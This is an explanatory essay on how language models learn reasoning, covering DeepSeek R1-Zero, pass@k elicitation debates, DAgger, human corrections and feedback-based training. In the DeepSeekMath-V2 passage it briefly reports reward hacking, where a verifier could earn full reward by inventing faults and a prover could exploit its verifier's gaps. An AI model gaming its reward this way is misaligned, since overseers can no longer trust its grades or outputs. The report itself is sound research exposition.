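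Go is also much easier to learn from scratch than reasoning in language. A Go board has 361 points, so a player never has more than a few hundred moves to choose from, and every finished game has a result. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of just 100 tokens. If it began by writing at random, it would almost never reach a correct answer and earn a reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that pre-training solves this problem by making sensible text likely, but also limits what later training can reinforce, because the model mostly samples the kinds of reasoning that pre-training made likely.

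The same difference caused problems when DeepSeek tried the kind of tree search AlphaGo used. Text had far too many possible continuations to search, and the engineers struggled to train a network to judge how promising a partial solution was. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence for the third step when the task is reasoning in words.

### Reinforcement learning without worked examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero among language models. Its engineers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it no worked solutions. They used a short prompt to tell it to reason before answering, and rewarded it only for correct answers and proper formatting.

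Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, although the training did not directly reward length.

The supplement to the published version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), tracks how the traces changed. Three people drew up a list of words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait". The model used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of a response, which may account for some of the later increase.

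R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can improve greatly after pre-training without human solutions to copy. It is much weaker evidence for the second step, because mathematics teachers commonly recommend checking one's work and trying another approach. People also supplied much of what the training depended on. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, each with a known answer.

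### What people added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, for the public. To get R1's first training examples, the engineers had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems several times each and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these traces in a natural, conversational style, but the reasoning came from R1-Zero. A language model then rewrote many more in the same style, and people checked the results.

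This changed the model's voice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The supplement gives a commercial reason, that users find first-person thinking more intuitive and engaging. It also warns that the style could lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the vivid patterns mainly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Phrases such as "Hmm, let me break this down" are part of a style that people chose for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after comments from peer reviewers.

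The table shows accuracy in per cent for R1-Zero and for each stage of R1. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first fine-tuning | After first reinforcement learning | After second fine-tuning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
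| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

R1 was trained from the same pre-trained model as R1-Zero, rather than from R1-Zero itself. Its 59.0% on AIME was measured after training on a few thousand restyled examples, before it had been trained on its own attempts. That score is 19 points below R1-Zero's final result, but it is a large gain over the 15.6% at which R1-Zero began, so the gap does not show that the restyled examples made the model worse.

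The finished R1 is slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and much better at programming and following instructions, but it still scores about nine points lower on CNMO and four points lower on GPQA Diamond. The human style may have lowered those two scores, but the models also differed in their data, rewards and length of training, so the cause can't be determined from these results. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond what people would think to include.

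DeepSeek tested the effect of one human preference more cleanly by training a smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without the reward for keeping to one language. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. The small drop in performance mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, which DeepSeek did not repeat on R1 itself.

The second round of fine-tuning also counts against a simple reading of the first step. It started again from the pre-trained model and used about 600,000 reasoning examples, most of them written by the model from the previous stage. The engineers sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The earlier model scored 74.0% on AIME, and the model trained to imitate its output scored 78.1%. A model can therefore do slightly better than the source it imitates if incorrect examples are filtered out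 first.

### Human reasoning in the pre-training text

R1-Zero had no human examples to imitate after pre-training, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says this text contained much reasoning about mathematics and code, which allowed the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

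Some of that text came from other AI models. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models on the web pages it had collected, though it told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. To test whether machine-written reasoning was necessary, its engineers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Copying from reasoning models can't explain that improvement, but mathematics written by people could have prepared the model for it.

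Results depend heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts with general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models' longer responses became repetitive. Models of 32 billion parameters and above did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B is small but specialises in mathematics, so the content of pre-training probably matters as well as model size.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied what a model needs before reinforcement learning can help it. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Llama model from Meta, on a version of the Countdown number puzzle. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

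Even before training, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, while Llama seldom did either. To test whether this explained the gap between them, Gandhi and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions that displayed chosen habits. They fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on examples of backtracking. With placeholder text of the same length, it scored only 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone didn't explain the improvement.

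Llama improved just as much when every example ended in a wrong answer. This agrees with Du and colleagues' result for traces with wrong answers, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't outperform its examples. A model that had seen only failed solutions went on to solve most of the puzzles, because the examples gave it useful habits and later practice rewarded attempts where those habits led to a correct answer. When the examples contained all four habits under study, practice strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

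A model wrote the sample solutions, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the value of human demonstrations. But Llama also caught up after further pre-training on mathematical web text selected for the same habits, which suggests that a model can learn these habits from ordinary writing. Both results come from one puzzle and very small models, but they still give a good reason to doubt the fourth step, since a few examples can determine whether practice works or stalls.

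### The claim that practice only draws out existing ability

If the useful habits are already in the pre-trained model, the solutions might be there too. Yue and colleagues argue that they mostly are, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the model find them more reliably. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model something new. The argument is based on pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, measured at large values of *k*. If a pre-trained model can solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, a model that solves it on the first attempt after reinforcement learning may only have become more consistent.

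An example with two problems shows how the average score can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. Suppose a model solves each problem in 1% of its attempts. Its average pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%$$

Training then raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to zero. The average pass@1 is now 30%, but the average pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

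Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The next table shows the percentage of 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, that Qwen2.5-7B solved over the course of one training run.

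| Measure | Before training | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| pass@256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model was nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt but solved about 40 fewer problems when given 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original missed.

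A model given 256 attempts could guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is less of a concern in programming because a program has to pass every test.

They also found that the original model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the likelier of its own attempts. This supports the claim that training had favoured reasoning routes already available to the original model, but the check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

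By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces did better than the original model at every number of attempts. By the measure Yue and colleagues use, copying a stronger model added new ability and trial and error did not, which is almost the reverse of the human-ceiling argument. However, the stronger model had itself learned partly by trial and error, starting from a much larger pre-trained model.

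Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. Letting the model make 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8 improved its coverage slightly, and they leave open whether far more training could raise its coverage above the original model's. They did not test R1-Zero, which is about twenty times the size of their largest model.

### The replies

Several researchers disagreed in 2025, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarise two kinds of reply in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Some researchers found that reinforcement learning improved reasoning when they judged the whole solution as well as the final answer. Others reported that longer and more carefully controlled training could extend the range of problems a model solves.

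Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that coverage usually falls, but dispute what this means. A typical training run makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success, so the problem already counts as solved for pass@256. More training on it can only make the model favour certain solutions more strongly, which can make it lose rare successes on other problems.

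Researchers tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through 20 passes over its training problems. Almost all the improvement in pass@1 came by the fifth pass. Between then and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 continued to fall, from 75.2% to 70.6%. A fall in the total can hide real gains, because during the same training the model became able to solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, even as it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

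Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal for such a group, so they used a rule that lowers the probability of each failed attempt. The model received no correct solutions, yet its pass@256 rose above the original model's on two difficult tests. Making its usual mistakes less likely presumably led it to try approaches it had rarely used. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On their other three tests, it gained less than half a percentage point or nothing.

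A defender of the elicitation claim could answer that failing 256 times doesn't prove a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 in a row about 77% of the time. But without a limit on the number of attempts, the claim is impossible to refute, because any model that gives every token a nonzero probability would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to a realistic number of attempts.

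A more useful reply is about what should count as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that each added step lowers the chance of completing a solution. Suppose a problem needs 30 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the problem about twice in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 21% of the time. This counts as elicitation if we look at the steps, since the model has learned no new kind of step, but as a new ability if we look at the problems, since it can now solve one that was practically out of reach.

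*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews evidence that models can learn through reinforcement learning to combine skills from pre-training. Whether they can learn completely new skills this way remains unclear, and theoretical work suggests that in many cases the model must already have a reasonable chance of producing good solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

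Cai, Fang and colleagues tested whether outside help could extend that range. They first found the problems that a model could solve only with many attempts or not at all. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The combined method raised it by 9.8 points over the original models.

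This is probably the strongest evidence against leaving examples out, because so few of them were needed. But the combined method also chose its practice problems more carefully, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. The worked solutions came from a teacher model. Human experts could write them instead when no stronger model exists, if the student model can learn from their solutions, which the last section showed is far from guaranteed.

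### What the proofs of 2026 say about a human ceiling

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a computer-checked version. In *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), The Quantum Insider reported that a startup's research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers.

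These results rule out the strongest form of the ceiling, in which a system built on human text can never get beyond what people already know. They don't establish that the systems used non-human reasoning. Mathematicians learn almost entirely from other people's work and still prove new theorems by combining known methods in ways that nobody had tried. Scott Aaronson, after whom the second conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. A proof that people can follow may still have come from a search that no person would have carried out, but readers can't tell from the finished text whether it did.

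A new proof also doesn't show which part of the training made it possible. Reinforcement learning may have given the model methods that its pre-training lacked, or made it reliable enough at familiar steps to complete a very long argument. The system may also have made so many attempts that a rare success became likely. Making many attempts is practical when a proof checker can recognise the one that works, and a fall in pass@256 could then be a serious loss.

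Telling these explanations apart would take a controlled comparison of three copies of one pre-trained model, all given the same computing budget. Researchers would train the first by reinforcement learning alone and the second on human solutions before reinforcement learning. The third would get no further training and would use its budget for extra attempts at the problems. So far, researchers have run parts of this comparison, mostly with models far smaller than the ones now proving theorems.

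## Correcting a wrong step

A correction draws on both ways of learning that the last section compared. The model attempts the task by itself, and a person then finds a fault in the attempt and either fixes it or explains what is wrong. The correction depends on the model's attempt, unlike a demonstration, and also shows where the attempt went wrong, which a preference comparison doesn't do.

A correction teaches more than an ordinary demonstration only if the faulty attempt stays in the training data, either as the text that the repair follows or as an example of what to avoid. Suppose a tutor reads the faulty list of primes from the first section, puts it aside and writes out a complete solution. If the developer trains only on that solution, the model learns from it as it would from any demonstration.

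### How one mistake leads to others

The standard argument for corrections comes from work on games and robots. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that makes a long series of decisions, each affecting the situation it faces next. Suppose it has studied an expert's driving and chooses wrongly in 1% of the situations the expert met. Its first mistake may take it towards the edge of the track, where the expert never went, so the 1% error rate doesn't measure how well it will drive there.

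Let ε be the error rate in the expert's situations and *T* the number of steps. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by step *t* is at most *t*ε. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon \le T^2\varepsilon$$

For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, *T*²ε is 100, or every step of the task. The true figure is lower because the sum counts some mistakes more than once. If the learner slips independently 1% of the time and never recovers, it gets about 37 steps wrong. The next table compares this learner with one that slips equally often but recovers at the next step.

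| Steps | Upper limit, *T*²ε | Wrong steps, no recovery | Wrong steps, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1.0 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the mistakes of the learner that never recovers, but only doubles those of the learner that does. Many tasks fall between these two cases. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each output depends on the one before, so a second mistake can cancel the first. Their formula for this task gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps.

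Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. The learner then takes control while the expert labels each situation it reaches with what the expert would have done. These labels are added to the earlier data, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. Many of the labels will agree with what the learner did, and the rest are corrections.

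To see why this helps, imagine a series of runs in which the learner controls the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. In each new run the learner keeps control for one step longer. That extra step matters only if the learner chooses differently from the expert, which happens with an average probability of ε. Let *u* be the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost when the expert handles everything afterwards. Each extra step then adds at most *u*ε on average, and over the whole task

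$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost. If every wrong step costs 1 and the expert can recover immediately, *u* is 1 and the learner makes about one extra mistake in 100 steps. If a wrong choice costs five steps even with the expert in charge, the limit is five.

The comparison between 1 and 100 depends on several assumptions. The 1% is now the error rate in situations the learner gets into, which are more varied than the expert's and may be harder to learn. The expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes, because if one wrong turn can ruin the whole task, *u* is as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. DAgger's guarantee also requires the number of training rounds to grow roughly in proportion to the task's length, and the training loss to be convex (bowl-shaped), which it isn't for neural networks.

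DAgger worked well in a kart-racing game where a human expert supplied the steering. A learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were all so similar. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program, a learner trained only on the program's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

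### A challenge to the argument

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that plain imitation can do better than this theory suggests. The paper analyses the logarithmic loss, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning of language models. When the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner uses the same weights at every step, the shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on that.

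The proof also assumes that some setting of the learner's weights would reproduce the expert exactly. This is doubtful for a small model learning from a person or a much larger model. People are also not fully consistent, and Foster and colleagues show that the growth can still be quadratic when the expert is inconsistent. They accept that corrections probably help in practice, but conclude that the theory doesn't yet explain why.

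Experiments with AI agents support the practical case for correcting a wrong step. *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of its training method, describes compounding errors as less of a problem for language models because they produce static text. That is less true of an agent that fixes software over dozens of turns, because if it opens the wrong file early on, everything it reads there becomes part of its context.

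Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to repair real software. At each turn, a random draw determined whether the small model (the student) or a larger teacher model acted, and the student acted more often as training went on. The teacher also recorded the action it would have taken at every turn, and the student trained on those actions. The table shows the percentage of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, that each model solved. In on-policy distillation, the student did all the acting and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

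| Student | Before training | Imitation | On-policy distillation | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 29.8 |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's predictions were from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With plain imitation, the gap shrank and then widened again as training continued, but with DAgger it stayed small, as the theory predicts.

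A simpler method lets the student begin and has an expert finish. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) switched from student to expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. They trained the student only on the expert's turns, and only when the finished repair passed its tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 14% more problems than one trained to imitate complete expert runs, and a 32-billion-parameter model solved 13% more.

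Both studies used models as teachers. A person could hardly label every turn of thousands of runs, so the second method, in which the expert steps in once, is closer to what people can do.

### Rewriting the first wrong line

Written reasoning is also a series of steps, since each line becomes part of the input for the next. The most detailed public description of how people correct it is circe's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a second-hand account of a friend who did this work for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI.

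The friend wrote a mathematics question with a single final answer. The model received that answer and tried to write reasoning that led to it. The friend marked the first line that failed and rewrote it, and the model continued from there. They repeated this until the whole solution was right, usually after three or four corrections. Because the model knew the answer in advance, some of the failures were probably forced steps of the kind Mendes and colleagues tried to discourage.

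The friend earned nothing for a question the model solved quickly, so the workers had a reason to look for problems just beyond the model's ability. circe trains language models on this kind of data, which makes the account somewhat more credible, but it is still one friend's experience of one company.

The primes problem shows why the person marks only the first failure. The model's first line lists 1 among the primes, and its second gives the sum as 78. The second line is a correct sum of an incorrect list, so calling it either right or wrong would be misleading. After the person rewrites the first line, the model can redo the addition.

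A developer can train the model to imitate the finished transcript. The model wrote most of it, so the few lines that the person wrote should change the model most. Those lines also come directly after text that the model tends to write, which is the advantage that DAgger's corrections have over demonstrations. The developer could leave the model's lines out of the loss, as Lauffer and colleagues did with the student's turns.

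The same transcript can train a step-scoring model, usually called a process reward model. Lines before the failure serve as examples of good steps and the failed line as a bad one, while anything after it goes unlabelled. The scorer learns to estimate, for each step, the probability *p* that it is correct. A common score for a whole solution of *n* steps is

$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Multiplying the scores of five steps at 0.98 gives a solution score of about 0.90. If one step drops to 0.2, the solution score falls to about 0.18, and the low step score shows where the mistake probably is. Multiplication also penalizes long solutions, as a hundred steps at 0.99 score only 0.37. Developers can use these scores to choose among many attempts or to reward individual steps in reinforcement learning. Step rewards avoid a weakness of GRPO, which discourages the correct steps in a failed attempt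 as strongly as the mistake.

### From marked steps to graded proofs

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that, on school mathematics problems, training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on steps, with much less labelling. Getting the reasoning right required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the best earlier system.

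Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to harder problems. They then had scoring models choose the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers.

Developers have since looked for ways to avoid the cost. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes it as costly and unsustainable to hire mathematicians to mark the first wrong step. To collect wrong opening steps, its researchers let a model continue from each candidate step and discarded the step if the model still reached the right answer. This test is cheap but can miss a faulty step, because a later mistake sometimes cancels an earlier one.

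When a task has exact rules, a program can find an error and give the reason for it. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model learns to return to an earlier point when its reasoning goes wrong. In Sudoku, the software around the model then deletes the failed branch and inserts a short note, such as a reminder that a step must fill exactly one empty cell. Learning to go back didn't by itself teach the model how to continue after such a note, so the training included examples of this.

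Most proofs are in ordinary language, so a program cannot check them in this way. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, November 2025) describes how mathematicians graded a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The engineers used these grades to train a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and then grades it. The verifier could earn full reward by giving the right grade while inventing faults. Experts therefore graded its lists of faults too, and the engineers trained another model to check those lists. The engineers then used the verifier's grades as rewards to train a model that writes proofs.

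A grade of 0.5 is not a correction, because it neither locates the fault nor repairs it. But the experts who judged the verifier's lists of faults were in effect correcting the verifier. In the last rounds of training, repeated checks by the models replaced the experts' grades entirely. By 2026, this seems to be the usual direction of step-level supervision, with people supplying the first judgements and programs or models extending them, although accounts like circe's suggest that companies still pay people to make corrections. DeepSeek's earlier worry about reward hacking also applies here, since a proof-writing model can learn to exploit whatever its verifier overlooks.

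### Learning from comments

A comment such as "1 is not prime" identifies an error, but the model must still correct it. The simplest way to train on comments is to have the model imitate revisions based on them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer and colleagues (2022) gave a model its own draft with a person's comment and had it write many revisions. They chose the revision most similar to the comment, then fine-tuned the model to produce that revision from the original request alone. About 100 human comments were enough to bring a version of GPT-3 roughly to human level at summarising. Only the largest models they tested, with 175 billion parameters, used comments accurately. This method is imitation learning from language feedback. Self-distillation with extra context instead trains the model to match probabilities along its first attempt.

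In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a larger model replaced the person, commenting on a small model's arithmetic and then rewriting the answer. One problem was −(−(50 + 92) × 47 − 30) + 4 − 2. The small model lost a minus sign, miscalculated 142 × 47 and got −6622. The first rewrite restored the sign in one line but lost it again in the next. A later rewrite reached the correct answer, 6706. Training then used the accepted rewrite and the original attempt as a preference pair, raising the probability of the rewrite relative to the attempt.

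After 700 such problems, Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 83.1% to 88.6% on GSM8K. It also improved from 40.7% to 53.3% at joining the last letters of words, which involves no arithmetic. On AIME 2025, with ten attempts per problem, it improved from 20% to 30%, a gain of only three problems.

A comment can also contain information that a numerical reward would lose. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that a correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8. They place the comment before the request and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it, so the model learns which kinds of answers receive which kinds of comments. The user can then get a good answer by asking for one that would receive praise.

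In ideal conditions, a model trained in this way follows Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

The first factor on the right is the original model's probability of giving answer *o* to request *x*, and the second is the probability that this answer would receive comment *c*. Suppose the original model solves the primes problem correctly 25% of the time, and a reviewer writes "correct and complete" on 90% of the right answers and, through carelessness, on 5% of the wrong ones. If the user asks for an answer that would earn this comment, the share of correct answers should rise to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.0375), or about 86%.

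The model can then produce new answers in this way, receive new comments and train again. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments the method matched or beat standard reward-based methods, including GRPO. It uses unfavourable and mixed comments that other methods would discard. However, the calculation depends on the comments reflecting the quality of the answers. If the careless reviewer praised half the wrong answers, the share would rise only to 37.5%.

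### Teaching a model to use corrections

All of this assumes that a model can make good use of a comment. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on four leading models of 2025, three from Google's Gemini 2.5 family and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model attempted hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. After a wrong answer, a teacher model that could see the solution gave a hint without revealing the answer, and the tested model tried again.

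The models improved with each hint but still failed many problems after several hints. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer three times. After the first hint it gave an argument against the teacher's objection, and after the second it repeated the answer without any reasoning.

Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on such conversations, using only mathematics problems. The model earned a reward of 1 if it reached the right answer within a fixed number of turns and 0 otherwise. The teacher could be the same model as the student, because the teacher's advantage came from seeing the solution. On a set of graduate-level mathematics problems, the trained model did almost as well with hints as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

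The improvement carried over to other subjects. The table shows percentage accuracy with hints from a teacher. The middle column shows ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model gets no second try.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
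| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The gains on visual puzzles and programming are modest, and two thirds of the total gain comes from the language puzzles. Gains were also uneven on ten other tasks that take several turns but involve no teacher. The trained model scored about five points higher on average than the original, but most of this came from a maze, a circuit puzzle and a word-grouping game. On the other seven tasks, the average gain was about one point, and the model got slightly worse at code editing.

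When the model was also trained to predict the teacher's hints, it could criticise its own attempts without seeing the solution. It did better this way than with hints from the teacher, who could see the solution. The model had presumably learned to recognise common mistakes, although this result comes from mathematics, where the teacher's hints in training were usually sound.

No person wrote these hints. Real users are often vaguer and sometimes mistaken, so the results may not apply fully to them. The training changes the model's weights to teach it a way of using context, but a later user's correction still lasts only for that conversation. Klissarov and colleagues leave open how to make such corrections permanent.

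### Taking over from a robot

In robotics, people often correct a model by taking the controls. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot's model uses camera images and a written command to move two arms. The engineers fine-tuned it on demonstrations, then let it attempt the tasks while operators watched some of the attempts. An operator who saw a mistake could take over by remote control and show the robot how to recover.

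Training used both good and bad movements, with labels to distinguish them. A second model estimated how many steps remained until the task was done. If a movement brought the robot enough closer to success, the training text included the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Movements by a human operator always received the positive label. When the robot is in use, it is given the positive label. This closely resembles Luo and colleagues' method, but with a one-word label instead of a comment.

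With this training, the robot completed more than twice as many espressos and items of varied laundry per hour as it had after demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. For box assembly, each of two rounds of training added 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an operator could step in. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second.

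It is unclear how much of this came from the operators. In another test, the robot became 50% faster at folding T-shirts and shorts with no corrections. In a third, it learned from its own attempts how to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would be unlikely to discover. They expect corrections to help less with speed and other fine details, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts do it inconsistently.

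### When the correction is wrong

A careless tutor might read the faulty attempt at the primes problem, which includes 1 in the list and gives the sum as 78, and reply, "You added wrongly. The sum is 77." This is a correction by the definition above, because the tutor has responded to the model's attempt, located a supposed fault and supplied a repair. It is also wrong, because the numbers listed do add up to 78. The definition should include such cases, since nothing in the record distinguishes them from good corrections and training will treat them alike.

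Checking the final answer would not filter out this faulty correction, because it reaches the right answer, 77. A model trained on it would learn to leave 1 in the list and to add incorrectly. Wang and colleagues' method relies on this kind of check. Lauffer and colleagues found that passing the software tests did not guarantee a useful example either, and they had to remove runs in which the agent repeated the same action or repeatedly read files.

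DAgger doesn't protect against a mistaken expert, because it guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the expert. The robot training has a similar weakness. Amin and colleagues say that labelling every human movement as positive is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also say that experts don't always do so. A clumsy correction therefore gets the same label as a skilful one, whereas the robot's own movements are labelled positive only if they are judged good enough.

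Wrong steps may do more damage than wrong answers. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models mistaken methods so that they could simulate students. The models did not reliably acquire a misconception from wrong final answers alone, even after as many as 1,600 examples, but they could learn it when the examples showed the faulty steps. Du and colleagues, and Gandhi and colleagues, found that models can learn to reason well from traces with wrong answers. The results probably differ because those traces contained varied mistakes alongside useful habits, while the misconception examples repeated the same faulty method. If so, a tutor who always makes the same mistake would do more harm than one who makes occasional random mistakes.

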